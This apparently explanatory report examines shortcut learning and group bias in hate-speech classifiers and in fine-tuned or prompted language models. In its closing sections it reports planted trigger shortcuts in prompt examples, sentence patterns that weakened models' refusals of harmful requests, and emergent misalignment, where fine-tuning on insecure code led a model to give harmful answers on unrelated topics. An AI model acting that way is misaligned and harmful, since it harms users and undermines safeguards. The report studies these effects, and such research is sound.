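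Comparing false-positive rates helps account for differences in base rates between groups, because the calculation includes only harmless texts. But the labels determine which texts count as harmless. Suppose 100 tweets in a dialect are harmless, but annotators label 40 of them offensive. If a classifier flags those 40 and 15 of the other 60, its measured false-positive rate is 15/60 = 25%, although it has wrongly flagged 55% of the harmless tweets. Biased labels can therefore hide a classifier's bias, and the 46.3% that Sap and colleagues measured may be too low.

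Davidson and colleagues tried to rule out differences in vocabulary by comparing only tweets that contain the same word. They did this for a sexist insult and for the spelling of the n-word that ends in "a", which African Americans typically use innocuously. Most of the gaps shrank but remained, and a few reversed.

Their figures can also be used to estimate how much these two words contribute to the difference between dialects. The classifier trained on the dictionary-based set labelled 22.2% of tweets in African American English as hateful or offensive, against 8.4% in white-aligned English. It flagged nearly every tweet containing either word, in both dialects. But the words appear in at most about 4% of the tweets in African American English and well under 1% of the others, so they can explain only about a quarter of the 13.8-point gap. Other insults may explain some of the rest. Davidson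 and colleagues expect that harmless features of the dialect also contribute, but they could not confirm this because they had no labels showing which of these tweets were abusive.

Swapping identity terms gives a cleaner comparison. If a researcher replaces "gay" with "straight" in a harmless sentence and the classifier's score changes, neither base rates nor labels can explain the change, because the rest of the sentence is identical. This method works poorly for dialects, which differ in many words at once, and it can miss bias tied to words that are only associated with a group.

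### Audits of moderation systems

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective API. They sent about five million queries in 2024. They swapped terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, comparing 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts.

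Mentions of most marginalised groups raised hate scores, especially in sentences that were not hateful. The bias was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people, and the word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were often slightly lower for Latino people than for white people. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased.

In ordinary testing, Google's service performed badly on texts about Muslims, but swapping the identity terms had little effect on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that other words, such as "Islam", caused the errors.

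A service that relies on identity terms can also miss hate speech that doesn't use them. In a collection consisting largely of implicit, machine-generated hate speech, Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the others. Google's service instead flagged too many texts. Of 400 texts about Jewish people in that collection, half were hateful, but the service flagged 385.

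Two audits from November 2026 examine systems that use large language models. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four models instructions for recognising hate speech and tested them on 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups. They calculated each group's excess error, which is its error rate minus the average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates.

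All four models scored above 95% on the full test when hateful and harmless texts counted equally, but two missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. Its explanations showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hatred of women, though such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. Giving the models a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

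On harmless statements, however, one model flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. When the wording was identical, the model flagged statements about Black people 3.6 percentage points more often than those about other groups, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 7.8 points. Much of the apparent disparity therefore came from the choice of test sentences.

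Moderation systems can still misjudge reclaimed slurs, which is a serious problem for the people who use them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts, with Perspective API as a baseline. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, so the labels were less likely to reflect outsiders' misunderstandings. Every system agreed poorly with these judgements, and for the n-word nearly all agreed less often than expected by chance.

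One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, so such posts are an unusual input for it. The annotators were also asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually cannot determine from the text.

The audits show that a newer system can have a good average score and still treat groups differently. They are not evidence that a small dataset caused the errors, because these language models did not learn the task from a small labelled set supplied by a website.

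### Unequal errors without a shortcut

Even a model that uses no shortcut can perform worse for one group. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts. The split uses the prediction that most models would make for each text if each model were trained on a different random training set of the same size.

| Part | Meaning | Example in comment moderation |
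|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that even the best possible rule would make, because the input does not settle the label | A comment that is insulting or friendly depending on who wrote it |
| Bias | Errors that arise because the majority prediction differs from the best rule's | Nearly every training set produces a filter that flags "I am a gay man" |
| Variance | Errors that arise because individual models differ from the majority prediction | A few training sets happen to produce a filter that flags it |

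"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not by itself mean unfairness. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the two groups, the difference in their error rates is

| (noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁) |

When a model predicts one of two labels, variance can also reduce the error. If the majority prediction is wrong, a model that deviates from it is right, and this deviation is negative variance in the formula.

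A small sample from a sub-population mainly inflates the variance. With only a few examples, what the model learns about the group depends heavily on which ones happened to be in the training set. Chen and colleagues describe the error for group a, given n_a training examples from it, by a curve:

error_a = α_a · n_a^(−β_a) + δ_a

The first term shrinks as the group's sample grows. The second, δ, is what would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

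Suppose that α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 5% for both groups, so the task is equally hard for each. The error is 6% for the larger group, which has 10,000 examples, and 15% for the smaller group, which has 100. Quadrupling the whole dataset would require 30,300 new labels and reduce the gap from 9 percentage points to 4.5. Adding 300 examples from the smaller group alone would reduce the gap to 4 points.

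More data of the same kind mainly reduces variance. It can also reduce bias if the learning method is flexible enough to approach the best rule as the dataset grows. Reducing noise requires more information about each case, such as the conversation around a comment.

None of the three parts of the decomposition reveals biased labels, a problem Chen and colleagues explicitly leave aside. If annotators consistently label harmless comments containing the word "gay" as toxic, the best rule for predicting their labels also uses that word, so the shortcut would count as correct under the decomposition.

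Chen and colleagues also applied their method outside moderation, to predicting book ratings from the text of reviews. The average squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Their estimates suggest that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the difference, which would mean that variance was the main cause.

A second task was to predict from clinical notes which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Of the 25,879 patients, 70.8% were white and 3.4% Hispanic, yet error was lowest for Hispanic patients, so sample size alone doesn't explain the differences between groups. Some differences did shrink as the training set grew. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% depending on the ethnic group. In such cases, Chen and colleagues suggest collecting either data on more patients or more information about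 each one. If the notes are less useful for predicting outcomes in some groups, only the additional information would help.

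## Why do good test scores not carry over to real-world text?

A filter can score well in tests for every group of people and still perform worse than expected on new comments. One reason is that randomly splitting a collection of comments into training and test sets gives both sets similar word patterns. If 80% of the comments containing "gay" in the collection are toxic, about 80% of those in each set will be too. A rule based on the word will then be right about as often in the test as in training, however large the test set is.

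### What the held-out test rewards

The damage appears once the correlation is gone. Tanaka and colleagues, who split the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, derive how much a model's reliance on s costs in use. Let h be the model's prediction and y the label, with 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. Let h̄ be the prediction averaged over the values that s takes in use, with c held fixed. If s carries no information about the label in use beyond what c provides, the average squared error is

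E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The first term is the error of the averaged predictor, which ignores the spurious feature. The second is how much the spurious feature makes the output vary, and it can only add to the error.

We can derive this by writing h − y as (h − h̄) + (h̄ − y), squaring it and averaging, which gives the two terms above plus 2E[(h − h̄)(h̄ − y)]. For a fixed c, h varies only with s, and y does not depend on s, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. The average of h − h̄ is zero, so the extra term is zero.

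In the held-out split, s does carry information about the label, so the extra term doesn't vanish. It can be negative and larger than the variation, and then the test rewards the shortcut. Suppose some comments are so ambiguous that their content doesn't settle the label, and half of them contain "gay". In the collection, 80% of those with the word are toxic and 20% of those without it. In use, half are toxic either way. One filter predicts 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the word, and another always predicts 0.5:

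| Average squared error | Held-out test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that uses the word | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Filter that ignores the word | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A developer who relies on the test would choose the filter that does worse in use. The 0.34 is the averaged predictor's 0.25 plus 0.09 for the variation.

The equation is exact only if the word doesn't help predict abuse on the live site. If abusive writers there also use "gay" as an insult, ignoring the word could make the filter worse. The equation also covers only squared error, so the same split doesn't apply to the share of wrong yes-or-no decisions.

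In an experiment on optimisation software by Tanaka and colleagues, the ranking of two models reversed after a change that should not have affected the answer. The model with access to all features explained 85% of the variation in an ordinary test but only 23% after the change. The model restricted to features that the change did not affect explained 45% both times.

### Models that tie in the test

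A held-out test also cannot distinguish between rules that make the same predictions on the collection. Suppose that "gay" and a certain insult always occur together in a collection. The two words then affect a linear filter's score only through the sum of their weights. Each training step changes both weights equally, so any difference between them at the random start remains at the end. One training run might give "gay" a weight of 1.5 and the insult 0.5, and another the reverse. The two filters give the same score to every held-out comment, but different scores to a new comment that contains "gay" without the insult.

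D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from cases like the ambiguous comments, where the data make the shortcut the best rule for the test. In those cases, every model trained on the collection would probably have the same fault. When training is underspecified, the fault depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines a program's random steps.

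To test this on text, the researchers pretrained a large version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each of two tasks: rating how similar two sentences are, and deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In the similarity task, they measured how much closer a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They did this for a range of professions and correlated the difference with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

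| Task | Held-out score of the 100 models | Correlation with the share of women in each profession |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Pronouns | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | 0.26 to 0.51 |

Models with nearly identical scores therefore relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. Held-out score correlated only weakly with this reliance (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), so choosing the highest-scoring model would not have been a good way to avoid the stereotypes.

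D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on MNLI and found that their HANS scores varied widely, as McCoy and colleagues had. They added tests with spelling mistakes, distracting negations and other disturbances. Scores on different kinds of test were mostly only weakly related, so a model that passes one may still fail another. These tests used specially built sentences rather than live systems, but a website that retrains its filter on the same comments with a new seed could change which harmless comments it removes without any change in the test score.

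### What changes between the test and use

Text in use can differ from the collection in several ways, and three of them need separate treatment because they call for different remedies.

A correlation can break, as the link between "football" and abuse did outside the football-heavy collection of tweets.

Real-world text can contain kinds of language that were missing from the training set. A classifier whose training examples of abuse all concern race and religion learns little about insults aimed at a political party's voters, so it may miss them even if it has learned no shortcut.

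The share of texts that really are abusive, called the base rate, can also change. This lowers some scores even if the classifier judges each kind of text as well as before.

### When hateful posts are rare

Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of hateful posts, and 95% specificity, meaning that it leaves 95% of the others alone. Its precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. If π is the base rate, then

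precision = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

For 10,000 posts, this gives:

| Share of hateful posts | Hateful posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |

On a balanced test, where half the posts are hateful, 19 out of 20 flags are correct. When only 1% of posts are hateful, about 11 out of 13 of the same classifier's flags are wrong. Its accuracy rises slightly, because it handles harmless posts better and most posts are now harmless. To regain 95% precision at the 1% rate without missing more hate, it would have to wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 harmless posts instead of one in 20.

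Research datasets contain far more abuse than live sites. In six that Wiegand and colleagues compared, between 9.6% and 58.1% of the posts were abusive, compared with an estimated 3% or less of random tweets. A developer who knows how common abuse is on the live site can calculate the resulting loss of precision in advance, but there is no such formula for the errors caused by unfamiliar language or by correlations that no longer hold.

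### From one hate speech collection to another

A simple way to look for those problems is to train on one collection and test on another. Wiegand and colleagues did this with all six, using the same word-based classifier each time and merging all labels into "abusive" and "not abusive". They report F1, and the formula for each label is

F1 = 2 × precision × share found / (precision + share found)

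Macro F1 is the average over the labels. The last column below averages their results on the other five collections.

| Training collection | Posts | How researchers chose them | Macro F1 at home | Macro F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 312,737 | nearly at random | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Tweets | 59,357 | nearly at random | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Mixed sources | 1,525 | nearly at random | 83.3 | 65.6 |
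| Mixed sources | 3,438 | by topic | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Tweets (football-heavy) | 16,165 | by topic | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Facebook posts | 15,000 | by topic | 70.4 | 62.6 |

The classifier trained on the collection of 1,525 posts did better on other data than those trained on ten times as many posts chosen by topic, so size was not the main obstacle here. The sampling method may not fully explain the difference, because the collections also differ in the kind of abuse they contain. The nearly random ones have more abuse with swear words, which are easy to recognise anywhere, while the others have more stereotypes and insinuation.

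A classifier trained and tested on the football-heavy tweets scored surprisingly high for such difficult material. When Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words such as "announcer" and "sport", about 0.2% of the vocabulary, macro F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they instead deleted 17 of the search terms that the collectors had used to find the tweets, it fell to 76.3, which shows that the classifier had also been using those terms as clues to the label.

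Other researchers had reported much higher scores on this collection. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) examined two methods with published F1 scores of 93% and 94%. One used a neural network to learn a list of numbers for each word and passed these lists to a set of decision trees. Its developers had learned the numbers from the labelled test tweets as well as the training tweets. The other used only a neural network. Its developers had copied the hateful tweets to balance the labels before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test parts. If there are three copies of each hateful tweet and 85% of the data is used for training, a hateful tweet in the test part has a 98% chance of having a copy in the training part.

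| Test | Decision trees | Neural network only |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| With the mistake corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Same collection, authors not seen in training | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| A different collection of tweets | 47.5 | 47.2 |

These are macro F1 scores, for three labels in the first two rows and two labels in the others. The first drop is due to a faulty test, not shortcuts. The further drop for unseen authors is more informative because it occurs within a single collection. One person wrote nearly all the racist tweets, and another wrote 44% of the sexist tweets still available in late 2018. A classifier that recognised only these two people and labelled every other tweet harmless would have been right about 88% of the time. A random split puts tweets by both people in the training and test sets, so it cannot reveal whether a classifier relies on recognising them.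 Splitting by author also has a weakness, because the test set could include hardly any racist tweets when their main author was in the training set.

Arango and colleagues then limited the training set to 250 tweets per author for each label and added hateful tweets from another collection. The new training set was half as large. On the separate test collection, F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 53% for one method and 62% for the other. They see this as evidence that the distribution of authors matters. This evidence is weaker than it looks because 42% of the test tweets were hateful, so flagging every tweet would have given an F1 of 59%. The retrained models flagged far more tweets than before, and their accuracy fell from about 60% to 52% and 56%.

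### Fake news

The same kind of failure can be more extreme in other tasks. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 100 languages, on 10,083 Urdu news articles labelled real or fake. The model reached an F1 of 0.929 on the held-out split. It labelled 99.7% of a second Urdu collection as fake, although half of the 13,388 articles were real.

Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 and an accuracy of 0.501 for this test. These cannot both be right, since labelling nearly everything fake gives an F1 of about 0.67 for the fake articles. The 0.005 matches the F1 for real articles alone, and averaging the two gives a macro F1 of about 0.34. The model was still useless on the second collection, but it did about as well as random guessing, not worse.

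The cause of this failure is uncertain. In the first collection, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35, while both kinds averaged roughly 165 words in the second. Haroon concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. Yet when he cut all articles in the first collection to at most 50 words and trained again, F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. The model therefore did not need the full difference in length to score well on the first collection. Some difference remained after the cut, so this result does not rule out Haroon's explanation. Topic may also have played a part, since politics dominates the first collection, while the second has much more about cricket and films. It would have been more informative to take the model trained on shortened articles and test it on articles from the second collection, shortened in the same way.

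In the other direction, a model trained on the second collection did much better, with an F1 of 0.771 on the first. In English, a model and two simple word-based classifiers all scored a perfect 1.000 when tested on the same collection they were trained on, where every real article came from the news agency Reuters. The model's accuracy on another English collection was 50.1%. A model could get the perfect score just by recognising Reuters' style, and a test set split at random from such a collection would contain no real articles from other sources.

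### One day on Twitter

Testing a classifier on a second research collection can show that it fails to transfer, but not how it would perform on a live site, because the second collection has its own artefacts. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closer to real use by drawing random samples from all tweets posted within 24 hours in September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

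They then tested publicly available classifiers, Perspective API and two small general-purpose language models. Their measure, average precision, starts from a ranking of all tweets by how hateful the model considers them. It is high if hateful tweets come first, and about equal to the base rate if the order is random. Across all models and samples, the average was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to probe known difficulties, 40% on existing research collections, and 9.4% on the day's tweets. For each language, the table shows the model that did best on the day's tweets:

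| Language | HateCheck | Research collections | One day of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 97.2% | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | – | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | – | 31.4% | 6.5% |

Average precision falls when hateful posts are rarer, which explains part of this drop. Some of the public classifiers may also have been trained on posts from the research collections, which would inflate the scores in the middle column. The samples contain few hateful tweets, only 31 in the Kenyan one, so the individual figures are uncertain.

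But the errors also suggest the other causes. On average, 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best model ranked highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Swear words tend to appear with hate in many research datasets, but on Twitter they are much more common without it. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Other false alarms quoted hate speech to criticise it.

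The hateful tweets that the models missed were often about politics or gender. Political hatred made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample, but it has received little attention in research collections. Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets that research collections focus on with the targets of hate in each sample. Detection was better where the two matched more closely (correlation 0.76). The number of labelled posts did not correlate significantly with detection, and the estimate was negative (−0.47). Detection was far better in French, with 18,071 labelled posts, than in English, with 590,142. With only 12 samples, these correlations are suggestive rather than conclusive.

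Scores can also drop because the new test defines hate speech differently from the training data. On Nigerian tweets, a classifier developed for Nigeria scored 30.9%, and Perspective API scored 8.6%. The Nigerian classifier may handle the local language better, but its training labels also partly followed the same definition and instructions as the new test. If two groups of annotators disagree about whether contempt for a party's voters is hate speech, a model trained on one group's labels will do badly on the other's, even if it has learned the first group's definition perfectly.

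Tonneau and colleagues conclude that these models make too many errors to remove posts without human review. With the best public models, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to find more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English, 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day. Reviewing 1% would uncover only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. The study tested only public models, and platforms also have private ones that can use a person's earlier posts and the surrounding conversation.

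A model can do well on a balanced test and still produce mostly false alarms in use, where hateful tweets are much rarer. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful and a model finds 80% of them by flagging 10% of all tweets for review, it wrongly flags about 9.5% of the tweets that are not hateful. On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and other tweets, its precision would be 89%. On the full stream of tweets, its precision would be 5.6%, or about 17 false alarms for every hateful tweet found.

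## Do large pretrained language models still learn shortcuts from small datasets?

A website with only 400 labelled comments does not have to train a filter on them. Its operator could ask a large language model to judge each comment, with or without a few labelled comments in the prompt as examples, or could fine-tune the model on all 400. Shortcuts can enter each time, but not from the same places:

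| Use | Effect of the website's comments | Possible sources of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without examples | none | the model's earlier training |
| Prompting with a few examples | the model reads them but its parameters stay the same | earlier training, the examples |
| Fine-tuning | training changes the parameters | earlier training, the labelled set |

The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model has before it sees the prompt, from "acquired" shortcuts, which it picks up from examples in the prompt.

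Most of the experiments described here tested models released between 2018 and 2025. We can't tell from these results how often the much stronger models in use in late 2026 rely on shortcuts.

### Prompting without examples

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, ChatGLM3-6B, Mistral-7B and three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat. The researchers took 3,000 sentence pairs from MNLI and added a statement such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis. The added statement is always true, so it shouldn't change the label. Yet GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and Gemini-Pro's from 76.2% to 53.1%.

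GPT-4 also predicted contradiction more often, which fits the old link between negation and contradiction in such datasets. But negation probably does not explain the whole drop, because GPT-4's accuracy fell to 67.4% when the researchers instead added a phrase without negation, such as "red is red", five times.

GPT-4 did much better on HANS than BERT did in 2019. It correctly classified every non-entailed pair in which the hypothesis reorders words from the premise, but only 73.5% of those in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

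Song and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4's accuracy seems to depend on how often a task appeared in earlier training. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the texts for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common, but under 3% for any other shift. A model that had learned the general rule would not fail so selectively, because the rule is the same for every shift.

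### Examples in the prompt

Suppose the operator puts four labelled comments in the prompt and both toxic ones happen to end with the same harmless sentence. The model might treat that sentence as the sign of toxicity.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, created this situation on purpose. They added a trigger, either an ordinary word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label, and then to test texts with the other label. Their models were two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. These are the OPT results, averaged over three collections of reviews and one of offensive posts:

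| Model | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Drop with trigger word | Drop with trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The trigger alone does not explain these drops, because accuracy changed by less than 4 points when it appeared in the test texts but not in the examples. In another test with eight examples, a trigger in one example did more damage than a trigger in four, so a single accidental feature in a short prompt can matter.

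The averages only partly support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. The largest model lost about twice as much accuracy as the others with the trigger word, but the four models differed little with the trigger sentence. On product reviews with the trigger sentence, the largest model lost the least, 34.6 points compared with 49 to 59 for the others. The smaller GPT-2 model lost only about one point with the trigger word, compared with 33.7 for the larger one, but this doesn't show that it resisted the shortcut, because its accuracy on ordinary reviews was only 50% to 52%, so it was essentially guessing.

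Song and colleagues turn this into a general claim that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, citing Yuan and colleagues among others. Yuan and colleagues' own numbers are mixed. The table gives accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise:

| Prompt | LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 13B | 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 46.4% | 6.0% | 53.8% | 73.5% |
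| Three examples | 59.5% | 12.4% | 3.1% | 71.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 42.1% | 56.8% | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Three examples and reasoning | 37.7% | 37.2% | 54.0% | 66.0% |

Only the second row shows accuracy falling steadily as models get larger. In that same setting, ChatGLM3-6B, one of the smallest models, scored 0%. The three examples were random MNLI pairs, too few to teach a reliable link between overlap and entailment, so the models had probably learned to associate the two earlier.

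The survey suggests that larger models learn better from examples, including misleading ones. This could explain the results of Tang and colleagues, whose examples contained a planted shortcut, but it would not mean that larger models are worse in general.

Accuracy on one half of HANS can also give a false impression of improvement. Step-by-step reasoning raised LLaMA2-Chat-13B's accuracy from 0.8% to 41.7% on non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, but lowered it from 95.9% to 53.9% on the entailed pairs. The average stayed at about 48%, so the model answered "entailment" less often but was no better at telling the pairs apart.

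Scoring programs can also introduce errors. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), Gemma and Llama models often answered every example in the prompt before the actual question, so a program that read only the first line scored the answer to the first example. Correcting this lowered the original Gemma model's average score from 0.596 to 0.546.

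### Fine-tuning on data with planted shortcuts

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a shortcut learned from labelled comments persists when those comments are no longer in the input. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned and compared BERT and three larger models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. The study does not cover prompting.

The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut. For an occurrence shortcut, they inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews at a rate that rose with the star rating, from none of the one-star reviews and a quarter of the two-star reviews to all of the five-star reviews. In another version, each text began by naming a country or a city, and the test used places absent from training, so a model could use the shortcut only by recognising which of the two the place was. For style shortcuts, a language model rewrote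 texts in a formal or casual register, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. For concept shortcuts, the task was to predict a beer's rating for palate, and the researchers attached a review of its aroma with the same rating.

Each model then took one test with the same correlation as in training and another with the correlation altered so that it misled. The table shows macro F1 in the two tests:

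| Task and shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings, "honestly" | 62.5 → 31.4 | 51.4 → 47.2 | 72.3 → 16.1 | 55.5 → 45.6 |
| Emotions, country or city | 84.5 → 41.8 | 74.0 → 72.1 | 71.8 → 70.8 | 77.8 → 76.7 |
| Emotions, formal or casual style | 80.5 → 31.3 | 70.7 → 34.8 | 75.4 → 39.8 | 73.5 → 42.1 |
| Beer palate, opinion of aroma | 90.5 → 69.4 | 79.7 → 77.2 | 78.8 → 69.9 | 66.7 → 44.1 |

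Llama 2 7B's performance dropped less than BERT's in all 12 settings that Zhou and colleagues tested, but the 13B model's dropped more than the 7B model's in most of them. On the emotion task, all four models lost more than 30 points when writing style was a misleading cue, but on Yelp reviews rewritten in different styles, Llama 2 7B lost at most 5.4 points. The largest drop in the table, from 72.3 to 16.1, was not statistically significant, probably because results varied greatly between runs. As with the hundred BERT models, a single run is weak evidence of how a type of model usually behaves.

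These are classification tasks, but developers also fine-tune models to write answers. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods for doing this. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) requires only that each answer be labelled good or bad.

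They built nine training sets covering document questions, arithmetic problems and instructions with constraints. In one set, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date and the rejected ones did not. In another, every correct arithmetic answer lay between 1 and 5. The spurious pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the data. They used each method to train Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on each set.

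More spurious data sharply reduced accuracy when the preferred response to every affected document question was "no answer", but some arithmetic scores barely changed or even rose. Supervised fine-tuning scored about 0.40 to 0.48 on several other document tasks, compared with 0.30 to 0.34 for DPO and KTO, but DPO and KTO did better in arithmetic.

A stable score does not prove that a model ignored the spurious pattern. A model that adds an unnecessary date to a correct answer has learned the pattern without losing accuracy. The study also had no training set entirely free of the pattern for comparison. The number of trained models, 162, equals the number of combinations, which suggests one run for each, so small differences could be due to chance.

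*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) varied the strength of the correlation in smaller steps. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that produce good results. The model could learn to call a search tool on maths problems because of a superficial cue in the prompt. This effect was clear when the cue matched the task in at least 80% of training examples and largely disappeared at 70% or less. The paper leaves open whether the same threshold applies to other cues or larger training runs, so the website's operator should not treat 70% as safe.

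### When sentence patterns stand in for meaning

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied a planted feature that is harder for a person to notice than the earlier ones, the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 synthetic examples. Each example linked two names, such as Paris and France, and the models had to supply the second. Each kind of link, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, had its own grammatical pattern.

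| Test sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same pattern, opposite meaning | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Same pattern, random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning, new pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern from another subject area | 42% | 51% | 40% |

The instruction-tuned versions usually gave the expected name even when the sentence meant the opposite, but they often failed when the pattern came from another subject area. Larger models did better with ordinary rewording, but not with patterns from other subject areas.

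However, the design makes the grammatical pattern unusually important. To avoid giving away the subject, the researchers wrote vague sentences, such as one stating that two things have "a fundamental association". That wording doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a country or a genre, so the pattern may be the best clue available. Some of the errors with borrowed patterns reflect the vague wording rather than a failure to use the meaning.

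Shaib and colleagues also tested models trained by others. In a tweet sentiment task, they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. GPT-4o scored 0.69 with familiar patterns and 0.36 with unfamiliar ones, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 and 0.48, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both. But they counted a pattern as familiar only if the model had already answered correctly with it, and instructions that worked once are likely to work again after a small change, whatever the reason. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what data these models had seen. They also report that borrowed patterns sometimes weakened models' refusals of harmful requests.

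### Emergent misalignment as shortcut learning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on programs with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains it as shortcut learning of a hidden factor. The original researchers had obtained the insecure code by asking a language model to write as if a malicious person were concealing the flaws. Every example therefore combined the task of writing insecure code with a malicious persona. Nothing in the data separated the two, so fine-tuning taught the model both.

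They describe the effect on other topics with a standard formula:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) · P(persona | prompt)

The sum runs over all personas the model can adopt. If fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more probable for every prompt, harmful answers become more common on every topic. For example, if half of this persona's answers are harmful and its probability rises from 0.1% to 5%, its contribution to the share of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 2.5%, even for questions about cooking.

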